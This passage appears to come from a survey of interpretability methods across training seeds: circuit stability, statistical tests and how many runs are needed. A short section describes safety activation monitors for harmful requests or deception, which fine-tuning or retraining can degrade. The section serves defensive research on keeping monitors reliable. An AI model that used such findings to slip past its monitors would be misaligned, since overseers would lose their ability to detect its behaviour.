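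Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which mechanisms can correspond. They are illustrated here with previous-token heads:

| Correspondence | What two runs would share |
|---|---|
| Functional | removing the head does similar damage |
| Developmental | the head appears after a similar amount of training |
| Positional | it is in the same layer, or at the same relative depth |
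| Relational | it supplies information to induction heads in a later layer |
| Configurational | its weights occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights |

Trott regards only functional correspondence as strictly necessary. The other kinds of correspondence strengthen the case for a shared mechanism. They can also fail separately, and such failures are informative.

To try out the scheme, Trott measured previous-token attention in nine runs at each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights. For a sentence of *n* tokens, the score of head *h* is

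R_h = (1/(n − 1)) Σ A_h(i, i − 1)

where A_h(i, i − 1) is the attention from token *i* to the one before it. At all four sizes, the highest score rose sharply between about 512 and 2,000 training steps. Larger models started slightly earlier and reached higher scores. The heads' positions varied much more. In the smallest model, the strongest heads were in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others, the same two layers as the heads that attend to clues about ambiguous words. They may partly be the same heads, since those clues came directly before the word.

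Trott concludes that these heads appear at a consistent time across runs but not in a consistent place. The evidence on timing is convincing because the rise falls within a narrow window. The average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same size adds little, since any curves that rise this way would correlate strongly. Trott did not remove any heads, so the study does not establish the one correspondence that the scheme requires.

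In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) introduce a test for whether two models use the same procedure. The test doesn't require a description of that procedure. They make several versions of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the procedure intact. If the two models share a procedure, two versions of the same model should be no more alike than two versions of different models. The score is 1 when versions of the same model are more alike than versions of different models only half the time, and 0 when they always are.

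Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers with hand-written procedures for checking whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Networks that sorted the list in different ways averaged a score of 0.43 with one another, but 0.01 with networks that used counting to find duplicates. They then tested language models on completing a sentence about John and Mary with the right name. Models from the same family, GPT-2 or Pythia, averaged at least 0.73 with one another, while models from different families averaged 0.13. They did not compare seeds. Since the test relies on similar representations, it could also miss a difference like the one in the two-clue model, where two runs use the same vector in opposite ways.

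### The case for studying training, and the best reply

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a science of AI has to explain how training produces a model's behaviour. Such an explanation would apply to every model the training process produces, rather than to a single set of weights. They would judge progress by whether researchers can predict a model's properties from its training setup, correct a run that is going wrong, and eventually design training to produce the properties researchers want. They accept that explanations of single models are useful to companies that must account for a product's behaviour, but consider them scientifically limited.

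Some neurons in image networks respond to a single category. They looked like natural units of explanation until Leavitt and Morcos found that they harmed performance. Ranadive and colleagues later traced them to an early stage of training, after which they were no longer needed. Chen and colleagues changed when a language model developed internal syntactic structure, which can only be done during training, and confirmed that this development triggers a later jump in grammatical ability.

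Biderman and colleagues also point out that anyone who averages over seeds has chosen to treat the differences between runs as noise. If the neurons involved in a task change from run to run, they argue, then a claim about what one numbered neuron detects describes a detail of a single model rather than a stable phenomenon. But studying how a model changes during training does not by itself solve this problem, because all the checkpoints from one run share the same seed.

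The strongest reply is that a finding from one model can carry over to others if researchers describe it in less detail. In the Pythia model with 160 million weights, Tigges and colleagues found that attention head 6 in layer 4 began to copy the correct name after about 4 billion training tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Yet the main steps of the model's procedure generally continued to account for more than half of the effect the researchers measured. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports a similar pattern for subject–verb agreement. The set of the three most important heads differed between step 2,000 and step 143,000 in every model examined, but a small set of heads, generally in late layers, carried the subject's grammatical number throughout.

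The two methods of modular addition may also be versions of one procedure. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found that neurons in both kinds of network follow waves of particular frequencies. For numbers *i* and *j* and modulus *n*, they model the network's score for a possible answer *k* as

h(k) = Σ cos(2πf(k − i − j)/n)

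summed over the *m* frequencies *f* that the network has learned. At the correct answer every cosine is 1, so the score is *m*. A wrong answer may match one wave well but is unlikely to match them all. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed for a clear margin grows only with the logarithm of *n*. The number that networks of several designs actually learned grew in the same way. This description covers both methods and any choice of frequencies, and it still makes a prediction that could have failed.

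Researchers have to compare runs to learn how coarse a description must be. Biderman and colleagues largely agree with the reply, since they also want descriptions that hold across models, but they deny that one model can show which descriptions do. A coarser description also doesn't help when runs compute different functions. "The network finds an auxiliary and moves it to the front" is true of every trained network in the question-formation experiments, but it leaves out whether the network follows the linear or the hierarchical rule.

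### Predicting the rule from attention patterns

When runs do follow different rules, it would be useful to know which rule a model has learned before giving it an unfamiliar sentence. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested whether attention patterns on familiar data reveal the rule. They trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of up to 40 brackets. A model could learn to check either that the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal or that the brackets are properly nested. Either rule fit the training data, because every training string satisfied both conditions or neither. The out-of-distribution test used 1,000 strings such as "(()))(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not properly nested.

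The models had one, two or three layers, two or four heads per layer, and one of three strengths of weight decay. For each of the 18 settings, Li and colleagues trained a model with every combination of five weight seeds and three data-order seeds. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On the test, 24% of the models accepted every string, as the counting rule predicts, and 10% correctly rejected at least nine in ten strings. Most of the others fell in between. Changing only the initial weights could shift the test score by more than 90 percentage points, and so could changing only the data order. Overall, the two had about equal influence.

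A string breaks the nesting rule wherever closing brackets have outnumbered opening ones, as at the fifth bracket of "(()))(". Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that gave every violation more attention than all the other brackets, or every violation less. They called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both violations and other brackets. No one-layer model had such a head, and none learned the nesting rule.

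Among the 180 deeper models, 96% of those with a hierarchical head scored above 50% on the test. But only 68% of the models that scored above 50% had such a head, so a model could follow the nesting rule without one.

Li and colleagues also analysed 79 question-formation models that differed essentially only in their seeds. They searched the first three layers for heads that attend to the main auxiliary just before the question begins. Of the 59 models with such a head, 76% generalised hierarchically, and these made up 85% of all the hierarchical models. By these figures, about 53 of the 79 models were hierarchical, including roughly 8 of the 20 without the head, so the head helps predict hierarchical generalisation but is far from decisive.

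A stricter test is to predict which rule a model follows when that model was not used to build the predictor. The table gives the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen model that follows the hierarchical rule (nesting, in the bracket task) above a randomly chosen model that does not, where chance is 0.5.

| Information used | Bracket models, familiar settings | Bracket models, unseen settings | Question formation |
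|---|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Depth, width and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 | not applicable |

If the predictor was trained on models with the same depth and weight decay, those settings predict the rule better than attention does. Attention is more useful when the settings are new, or for telling apart runs with the same settings. In every bracket setting where scores varied widely, models with a hierarchical head tended to do better than those without.

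A head that predicts the nesting rule need not help the model follow it. Li and colleagues replaced all the learned attention in each bracket model with equal attention to every earlier token. In models whose hierarchical heads always favoured violations, performance on the test strings fell, which is consistent with the model using those heads to detect bad nesting. But the most common kind of hierarchical head favours violations only when the string ends in one, and otherwise favours the remaining brackets. Models with these heads followed the nesting rule more closely after the change, so the heads had hindered them from following the rule they predicted. Removing heads one at a time had similar but smaller effects.

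In the question-formation models, flattening the attention of the predictive heads changed the average test score by less than one percentage point. Other heads may have compensated, so this is only weak evidence that the predictive heads have no role. In the bracket experiments, flattening attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, even where it greatly changed the answers to unfamiliar ones. An intervention tested on familiar data can therefore miss a component that matters on unfamiliar data.

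Like claims about architecture and data, these predictions need evidence from many trained models. Li and colleagues could link an attention head to a rule only because they had many models whose rules they already knew. Someone with one deployed model can look for the same head, but without comparable runs they won't know how often it accompanies the rule.

### Monitors and edits after retraining

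Safety researchers build some tools from findings about a single model. An activation monitor, for example, is usually a probe that uses a model's activations to flag harmful requests or signs of deception. If a company retrains the model from a new random seed, the monitor may rely on an attention head that now does something else, or on a direction in the residual stream that no longer has the same meaning.

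Most of the evidence comes from the milder case of updating an existing model. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) describes tests of fixed monitors across 2,520 combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and seed. Storing the weights less precisely had little effect, but fine-tuning often made the monitors less accurate. Realigning the new activations with the old ones fixed all 111 cases selected for repair, without new labelled examples.

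*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also reports that ordinary probes deteriorated when fine-tuning changed how a model refuses requests. Probes that use each input's similarity to a set of reference inputs deteriorated less. Rotation does not change these similarities, so this result is consistent with the finding that representations from different runs partly match after rotation.

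A monitor built for one model can sometimes be used on an entirely different model by fitting a map between their internal activations. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), a probe trained on the 70-million-weight Pythia was transferred through such a map to the 160-million-weight version, where it worked about as well as a probe trained directly on that model. Directions that make a model answer in another language transferred well for some languages and poorly for others.

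Knowledge edits are more closely tied to particular weights. An edit changes selected weights so that a model gives a different answer about some fact, and later fine-tuning can undo it. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that edited facts are fragile because they are concentrated in the altered layer, while facts from pretraining are spread over several. It reports that freezing the edited layer during fine-tuning helps preserve the edit. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) reports no such benefit, though tuning only the edited layers erased the most edits.

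Retraining from scratch removes the edit, so developers have to find the relevant weights again in the new model. They also have to repeat the intervention that justified the edit or monitor, because a head with the same attention pattern may support a rule in one run and work against it in another.

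## How to test an interpretability claim across seeds

If a researcher finds different circuits in two training runs of the same model, the training seed may be the reason. But different prompts, different random starting weights in a probe, or different settings in the analysis software can also change the result, even when the language model stays the same.

### What a "seed" refers to

Researchers use the word "seed" for several sources of variation. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, tested whether language models represent who leaves in "John promised Mary to leave" (John) and "John told Mary to leave" (Mary). They trained each probe from three seeds, and its accuracy had a standard deviation of at most 0.064, or about three of their 48 sentences. Probe noise is therefore unlikely to explain their main result, that probes recover more than the models' answers reveal.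 But they had only one trained copy of each model, so varying the probe seed doesn't test whether their findings about particular layers would hold after another pretraining run. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026), the seeds determine which prompts the researchers use.

To find out how much the training seed matters, researchers can repeat the analysis several times within each run, with new prompts and new probe seeds. If σ_S is the standard deviation due to the training seed, σ_E the standard deviation of repeated analyses of one model, and *K* the number of repetitions per run, then

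variance between run averages = σ_S² + σ_E² / K

Suppose that measuring ten runs once each gives a standard deviation of 3.2 points, and measuring one run repeatedly gives a standard deviation of 3. The seed then accounts for a standard deviation of only √(3.2² − 3²), or about 1.1 points.

### How much circuits vary within one model

Circuit-finding software averages the effect of each connection between components over many prompts, but that effect varies greatly between prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2, each with a billion weights. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect was often about half its mean. With a common fast approximation of the effect, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

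They then repeated the search on different sets of prompts and compared the circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either:

J = |E₁ ∩ E₂| / |E₁ ∪ E₂|

Two circuits of 20 connections that share 15 have a Jaccard index of 0.6. Méloux and colleagues found an average index of 0.56 when they resampled the original prompts with replacement, and about 0.8 when they used new or paraphrased prompts. The lower figure may partly come from the resampling, which repeats some prompts and leaves out about 37% of them. Changing the settings could matter much more. In one Llama model, some settings gave circuits with an index below 0.1 compared with the median circuit. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

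In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) systematically varied the settings on the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small. Of 15,840 combinations, all taken from published practice, 7,561 yielded a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim about which layers do the computation and how many components take part. The claims differed in 73% of pairs of combinations. The most common claim was that the computation happens in early layers, and the next most common was that it happens in late layers.

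Much of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. Among circuits of equal size, the claims differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 42% for random circuits. But the 27% average includes very large circuits, which all led to the same claim. For circuits of 10 to 2,000 connections, the claims differed in 34% to 58% of pairs. Sampling different prompts hardly affected the claims, probably because a claim is much less detailed than a list of connections.

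Circuits with different connections can still do the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using a task in which the model copies a word from an earlier random sequence. They extracted circuits separately for rarer and more common words, using three different sets of sequences for each frequency range. Within a frequency range, the average Jaccard index between extractions was 0.80 in the smallest model and 0.39 in the largest, which has 1.4 billion weights. But connections found only with rare words helped almost as much with common words as with rare ones. The connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model but the smallest. As a check, the researchers trained small transformers to switch between two rules, and the same tests detected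 different computations in those models.

Mahale argues that differing circuits are not interchangeable, because they hardly agreed on which examples they answered correctly (κ = 0.015). But this low agreement could have other causes. The smallest circuits were right about half the time, about as often as guessing between two names would be, so their agreement should be close to chance. The largest were right about 95% of the time, and their few errors could be unrelated even if they followed the same procedure. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested more directly whether one circuit could substitute for another, though on simpler tasks and with the search method held fixed.

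Two searches of the same 1.4-billion-weight model can find circuits with a Jaccard index of only 0.4, so an index of 0.4 between circuits from two training runs doesn't necessarily mean the seed caused the difference. Comparing training runs also requires matching their heads, and matching errors lower the index further.

### How many runs are enough

If a share *q* of all runs follows a different rule, the probability that none of *n* independent runs follows it is (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 20% and five runs, that probability is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. It takes 14 runs to bring it below 5%.

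| Share of runs with the other rule | Missed by 5 runs | Missed by 10 runs | Missed by 25 runs | Runs needed to get below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | under 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 0.4% | 14 |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 7% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 28% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 78% | 299 |

Even if all *n* runs follow one rule, other seeds could lead to a different one. The same formula gives a 95% upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n) on the share of seeds that would. That limit is 45% for five runs, 26% for ten and 11% for 25.

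Estimating how common a rule is takes more runs than discovering it. The standard error of the estimated share is √(q(1 − q)/n), where q is the true share and n is the number of runs. If the true share is 20%, the standard error is about 11 percentage points with 14 runs and 4.5 points with 80. In *The Explainability Illusion* (2026), three image models trained on the same kind of data from different seeds fell into three different categories of explainability. Three runs are enough to show that several outcomes are possible, but too few to estimate reliably how often each occurs.

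Five runs are also too few for some standard tests. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026) points out that the two-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a common test for paired results, cannot give a p-value below 0.05 with five pairs of runs. Even if one method wins with every seed, the p-value is 2/2⁵, or 0.0625.

### When a mean hides two clusters

Researchers usually summarise repeated runs with a mean and standard deviation, which can be misleading when the outcomes are bimodal. Suppose 80% of runs score 100% on a grammar test and 20% score 0%. In a study with five runs, the chance that all five succeed is 33%, and the reported result would be 100 ± 0. The chance that exactly one fails is 41%, and the reported result would be 80 ± 45, although no run scores near 80%.

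Plotting every run's score shows differences that the mean and standard deviation can miss. If half the runs score 20% and half score 80%, the mean is 50% and the standard deviation is 30 percentage points. Runs spread evenly from 0% to 100% have the same mean and a standard deviation of 29 points.

Hartigan's dip test checks whether the scores could plausibly have come from a distribution with a single peak. It starts from the cumulative curve F_N(x), the share of the *N* runs that score *x* or less. With a single peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. With two clusters, it is steep, then flat, then steep again. *Modeling the Metallicity Distribution of Globular Clusters* (2010), a study of star clusters, describes the test as a search for that flat step. Di Martino, Cinelli and Cerqueti (2025), in *Z-Dip*, give the formula:

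Dip = min over single-peaked curves G of [ max over x of |F_N(x) − G(x)| ]

The dip is the largest gap between the observed curve and the single-peaked curve that fits it best. If half the runs score exactly 0% and half exactly 100%, the dip reaches its maximum of 0.25. If 20% of the runs are in one cluster and 80% in the other, the dip is only 0.1, however far apart the clusters are, so a small minority of runs is harder to detect.

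The p-value is estimated by drawing many samples of *N* numbers from a uniform distribution and counting how often their dip is at least as large as the observed one. These chance dips shrink as *N* grows, so a dip of 0.1 is unremarkable with ten runs but would be strong evidence of separate clusters with 1,000. To make results from different numbers of runs comparable, Di Martino and colleagues subtract the average chance dip for the same *N* and divide by the standard deviation of the chance dips.

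With few runs, the dip test often misses real clusters. *Handicap principle implies emergence of dimorphic mating displays* (2015), a study of animal ornaments, showed this on small samples known to be bimodal. It also proposed a more sensitive version that compares the data with the best-fitting single-peaked distribution instead of a uniform one. A non-significant result from ten runs is therefore no evidence that they form a single cluster.

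Zhao and colleagues applied the dip test to 80 runs of their multiple-choice experiment and rejected a single-peaked distribution of loss on the questions (p < 0.001). The general training loss formed one smooth peak, so the clusters were specific to the task and the usual training curve would not have revealed them.

### Resampling runs and examples together

The test sentences are a sample too, and another set might give a different result. Sellam and colleagues developed the multi-bootstrap to account for the choice of runs and the choice of examples at once. It starts from a table of scores, here for three runs on four sentences, with 1 for a correct answer:

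| Sentence | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The average is 8/12, or 67%. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Draw three runs at random with replacement, for example A, C and C.
2. Draw four sentences the same way, for example 1, 3, 3 and 4.
3. Build the new table from every drawn run on every drawn sentence, and take its average.
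4. Repeat this many times, typically 1,000, and use the spread of the averages as the uncertainty of the original one.

For the draw above, the new table is

| Sentence | Run A | Run C | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

with an average of 6/12, or 50%. Drawing A, A and B with sentences 1, 2, 2 and 4 gives 83%. Every drawn run faces the same drawn sentences, which preserves the fact that some sentences are hard for all runs.

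To compare two methods, researchers calculate the difference between their averages in each draw. The p-value for an improvement is the share of draws in which the method expected to be better does worse. If both methods start from the same pretrained runs, each draw uses the same runs for both. Otherwise, the software draws runs separately for each method but uses the same sentences for both.

Sellam and colleagues applied this to gender bias in BERT. They measured how closely a model's tendency to link 60 occupations with "he" or "she" followed real employment figures. This correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 between pretraining seeds, although accuracy on the same sentences hardly varied. They then compared two ways of training on text with swapped pronouns, either briefly after normal pretraining or throughout it. Training on it throughout seemed to reduce the correlation by a further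 0.06 to 0.07, but the p-value depended on what they resampled:

| Resampled | p-value |
|---|---|
| Runs only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Runs and occupations | 0.132 |

Resampling only the seeds can make a result look more convincing than it is, and so can ignoring the variation between seeds. In *Longer Records, Broader Invariance*, one small effect had a 95% interval of 0.0004 to 0.0075 when the researchers averaged over five seeds first. When they resampled the seeds as well, the interval widened to −0.0031 to 0.0128, which includes zero, and they reported no effect.

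Comparisons between pairs of runs are not independent, because many pairs share a run. Twenty-five runs form 300 pairs, and each run appears in 24 of them. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* reports that intervals were two to three times wider when the researchers resampled whole models instead of pairs.

The multi-bootstrap can't make up for having too few runs. Its mathematical guarantee applies when the numbers of runs and examples are both large. If five runs all follow the hierarchical rule, every resample will too, and the interval won't show that another rule exists.

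### Cheaper substitutes for full retraining

Few researchers can afford to pretrain many models to study variation between seeds. The easiest alternative is to use a released suite, such as the 25 BERTs, the repeated Pythia runs or the Mistral project's ten GPT-2 models. These suites have too few runs to reliably reveal a rule that appears in 5% of runs. In their main runs, the seed changes both the initial weights and the data order. Trott adds that publicly available models are not a representative sample of possible models, because their developers built them for particular research or commercial purposes.

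Researchers can train a small model hundreds of times and control every seed, but it may be unable to learn the behaviour they want to study, or may learn it differently from a larger model. Zhao and colleagues found one cluster in three-layer networks trained on question formation but two in six-layer networks. Rivière and Trott found that the attention heads they studied depended more on word position in the smallest Pythia model than in a larger one, so their variation between seeds may not be the same in larger models.

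Partial reinitialisation resets only the top of a pretrained model before further training, as Zhao and colleagues did with Qwen2.5. The half-billion-weight model then needed only two passes through a modest dataset, which made 80 runs feasible. For some experiments with the 1.5-billion-weight version, they could still run only 20.

All these copies inherit the same lower layers, so the method misses any variation that arises there during pretraining. It could show whether several new top layers learn to use the same information, but not whether another pretraining run would have stored that information in the middle layers. The continued training was also too limited to restore the original model's accuracy, so some differences between copies may reflect how far each had recovered from the reset.

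There is little evidence from repeated full pretraining of large models, and researchers usually have only one run of the largest models to study. The main Pythia suite of repeated runs stops at 410 million weights. Yamaguchi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-weight model with three seeds, and the ten 7-billion-weight models trained by Madaan and colleagues are not public. Even if ten runs agree, a quarter of all runs could still behave differently.

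### Testing whether syntax peaks in the middle layers

"Syntax peaks in the middle layers" is too vague to fail a test, because almost any profile has a high point near the middle. A testable version is that, in at least 80% of BERTs trained with Sellam and colleagues' procedure, a linear probe identifies each word's grammatical head more accurately from layers 5 to 8 than from the layers below or above. Confirming this would show that a probe can read the information from those layers, but not that the model uses it.

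For each run *r*, let L_r, M_r and U_r be the probe's average accuracy in layers 1 to 4, 5 to 8 and 9 to 12, after subtracting its accuracy on the same layers of an untrained network. Then

D_r = M_r − max(L_r, U_r)

A run shows the pattern if D_r is at least 2 percentage points. This margin prevents a nearly flat profile from counting as a peak. Fixing the layers in advance avoids the bias of choosing the best one after seeing the scores. Lu and colleagues reported each probe's best accuracy over all layers and several combinations of word positions, which they acknowledge makes the figure optimistic.

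Before looking at the main results, the researchers should publish the sentences, the margin and the code used to reach a conclusion from the scores. Mahale published such a plan and drafted an abstract for each possible outcome. The researchers then repeat the analysis on one BERT with new probe seeds and new sentences. If a single measurement of D_r has a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of 16 repetitions has a standard deviation of 0.5, which is precise enough to classify most runs. They measure all 25 runs this way and plot each result.

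They should also repeat the test under eight analyses, combining two syntactic tasks, two kinds of probe, and scores with and without the untrained baseline. Any of the following would count as failure to support the claim:

- two or more of the 25 runs have a D_r below 2 points in the main analysis;
- the 95% multi-bootstrap interval for the average D_r extends below 2 points;
- fewer than seven of the eight analyses support the claim.

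The test allows only one exception in 25 runs because the claim is that the pattern holds in at least 80% of runs. With one exception, the 95% upper limit on the true share of exceptions is 18%, which is within the 20% the claim allows, but with two it rises to 23%. A dip test on the 25 values could provide evidence of separate clusters, but with so few runs it could also miss them, so a non-significant result should not count in the claim's favour.

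Suppose D_r is 6 points in 22 runs and −4 points in the other three. The average is 4.8 points, well above the margin, so a study that reported only the average would conclude that syntax peaks in the middle layers. But under the rules set in advance, the claim fails because of the three exceptions.
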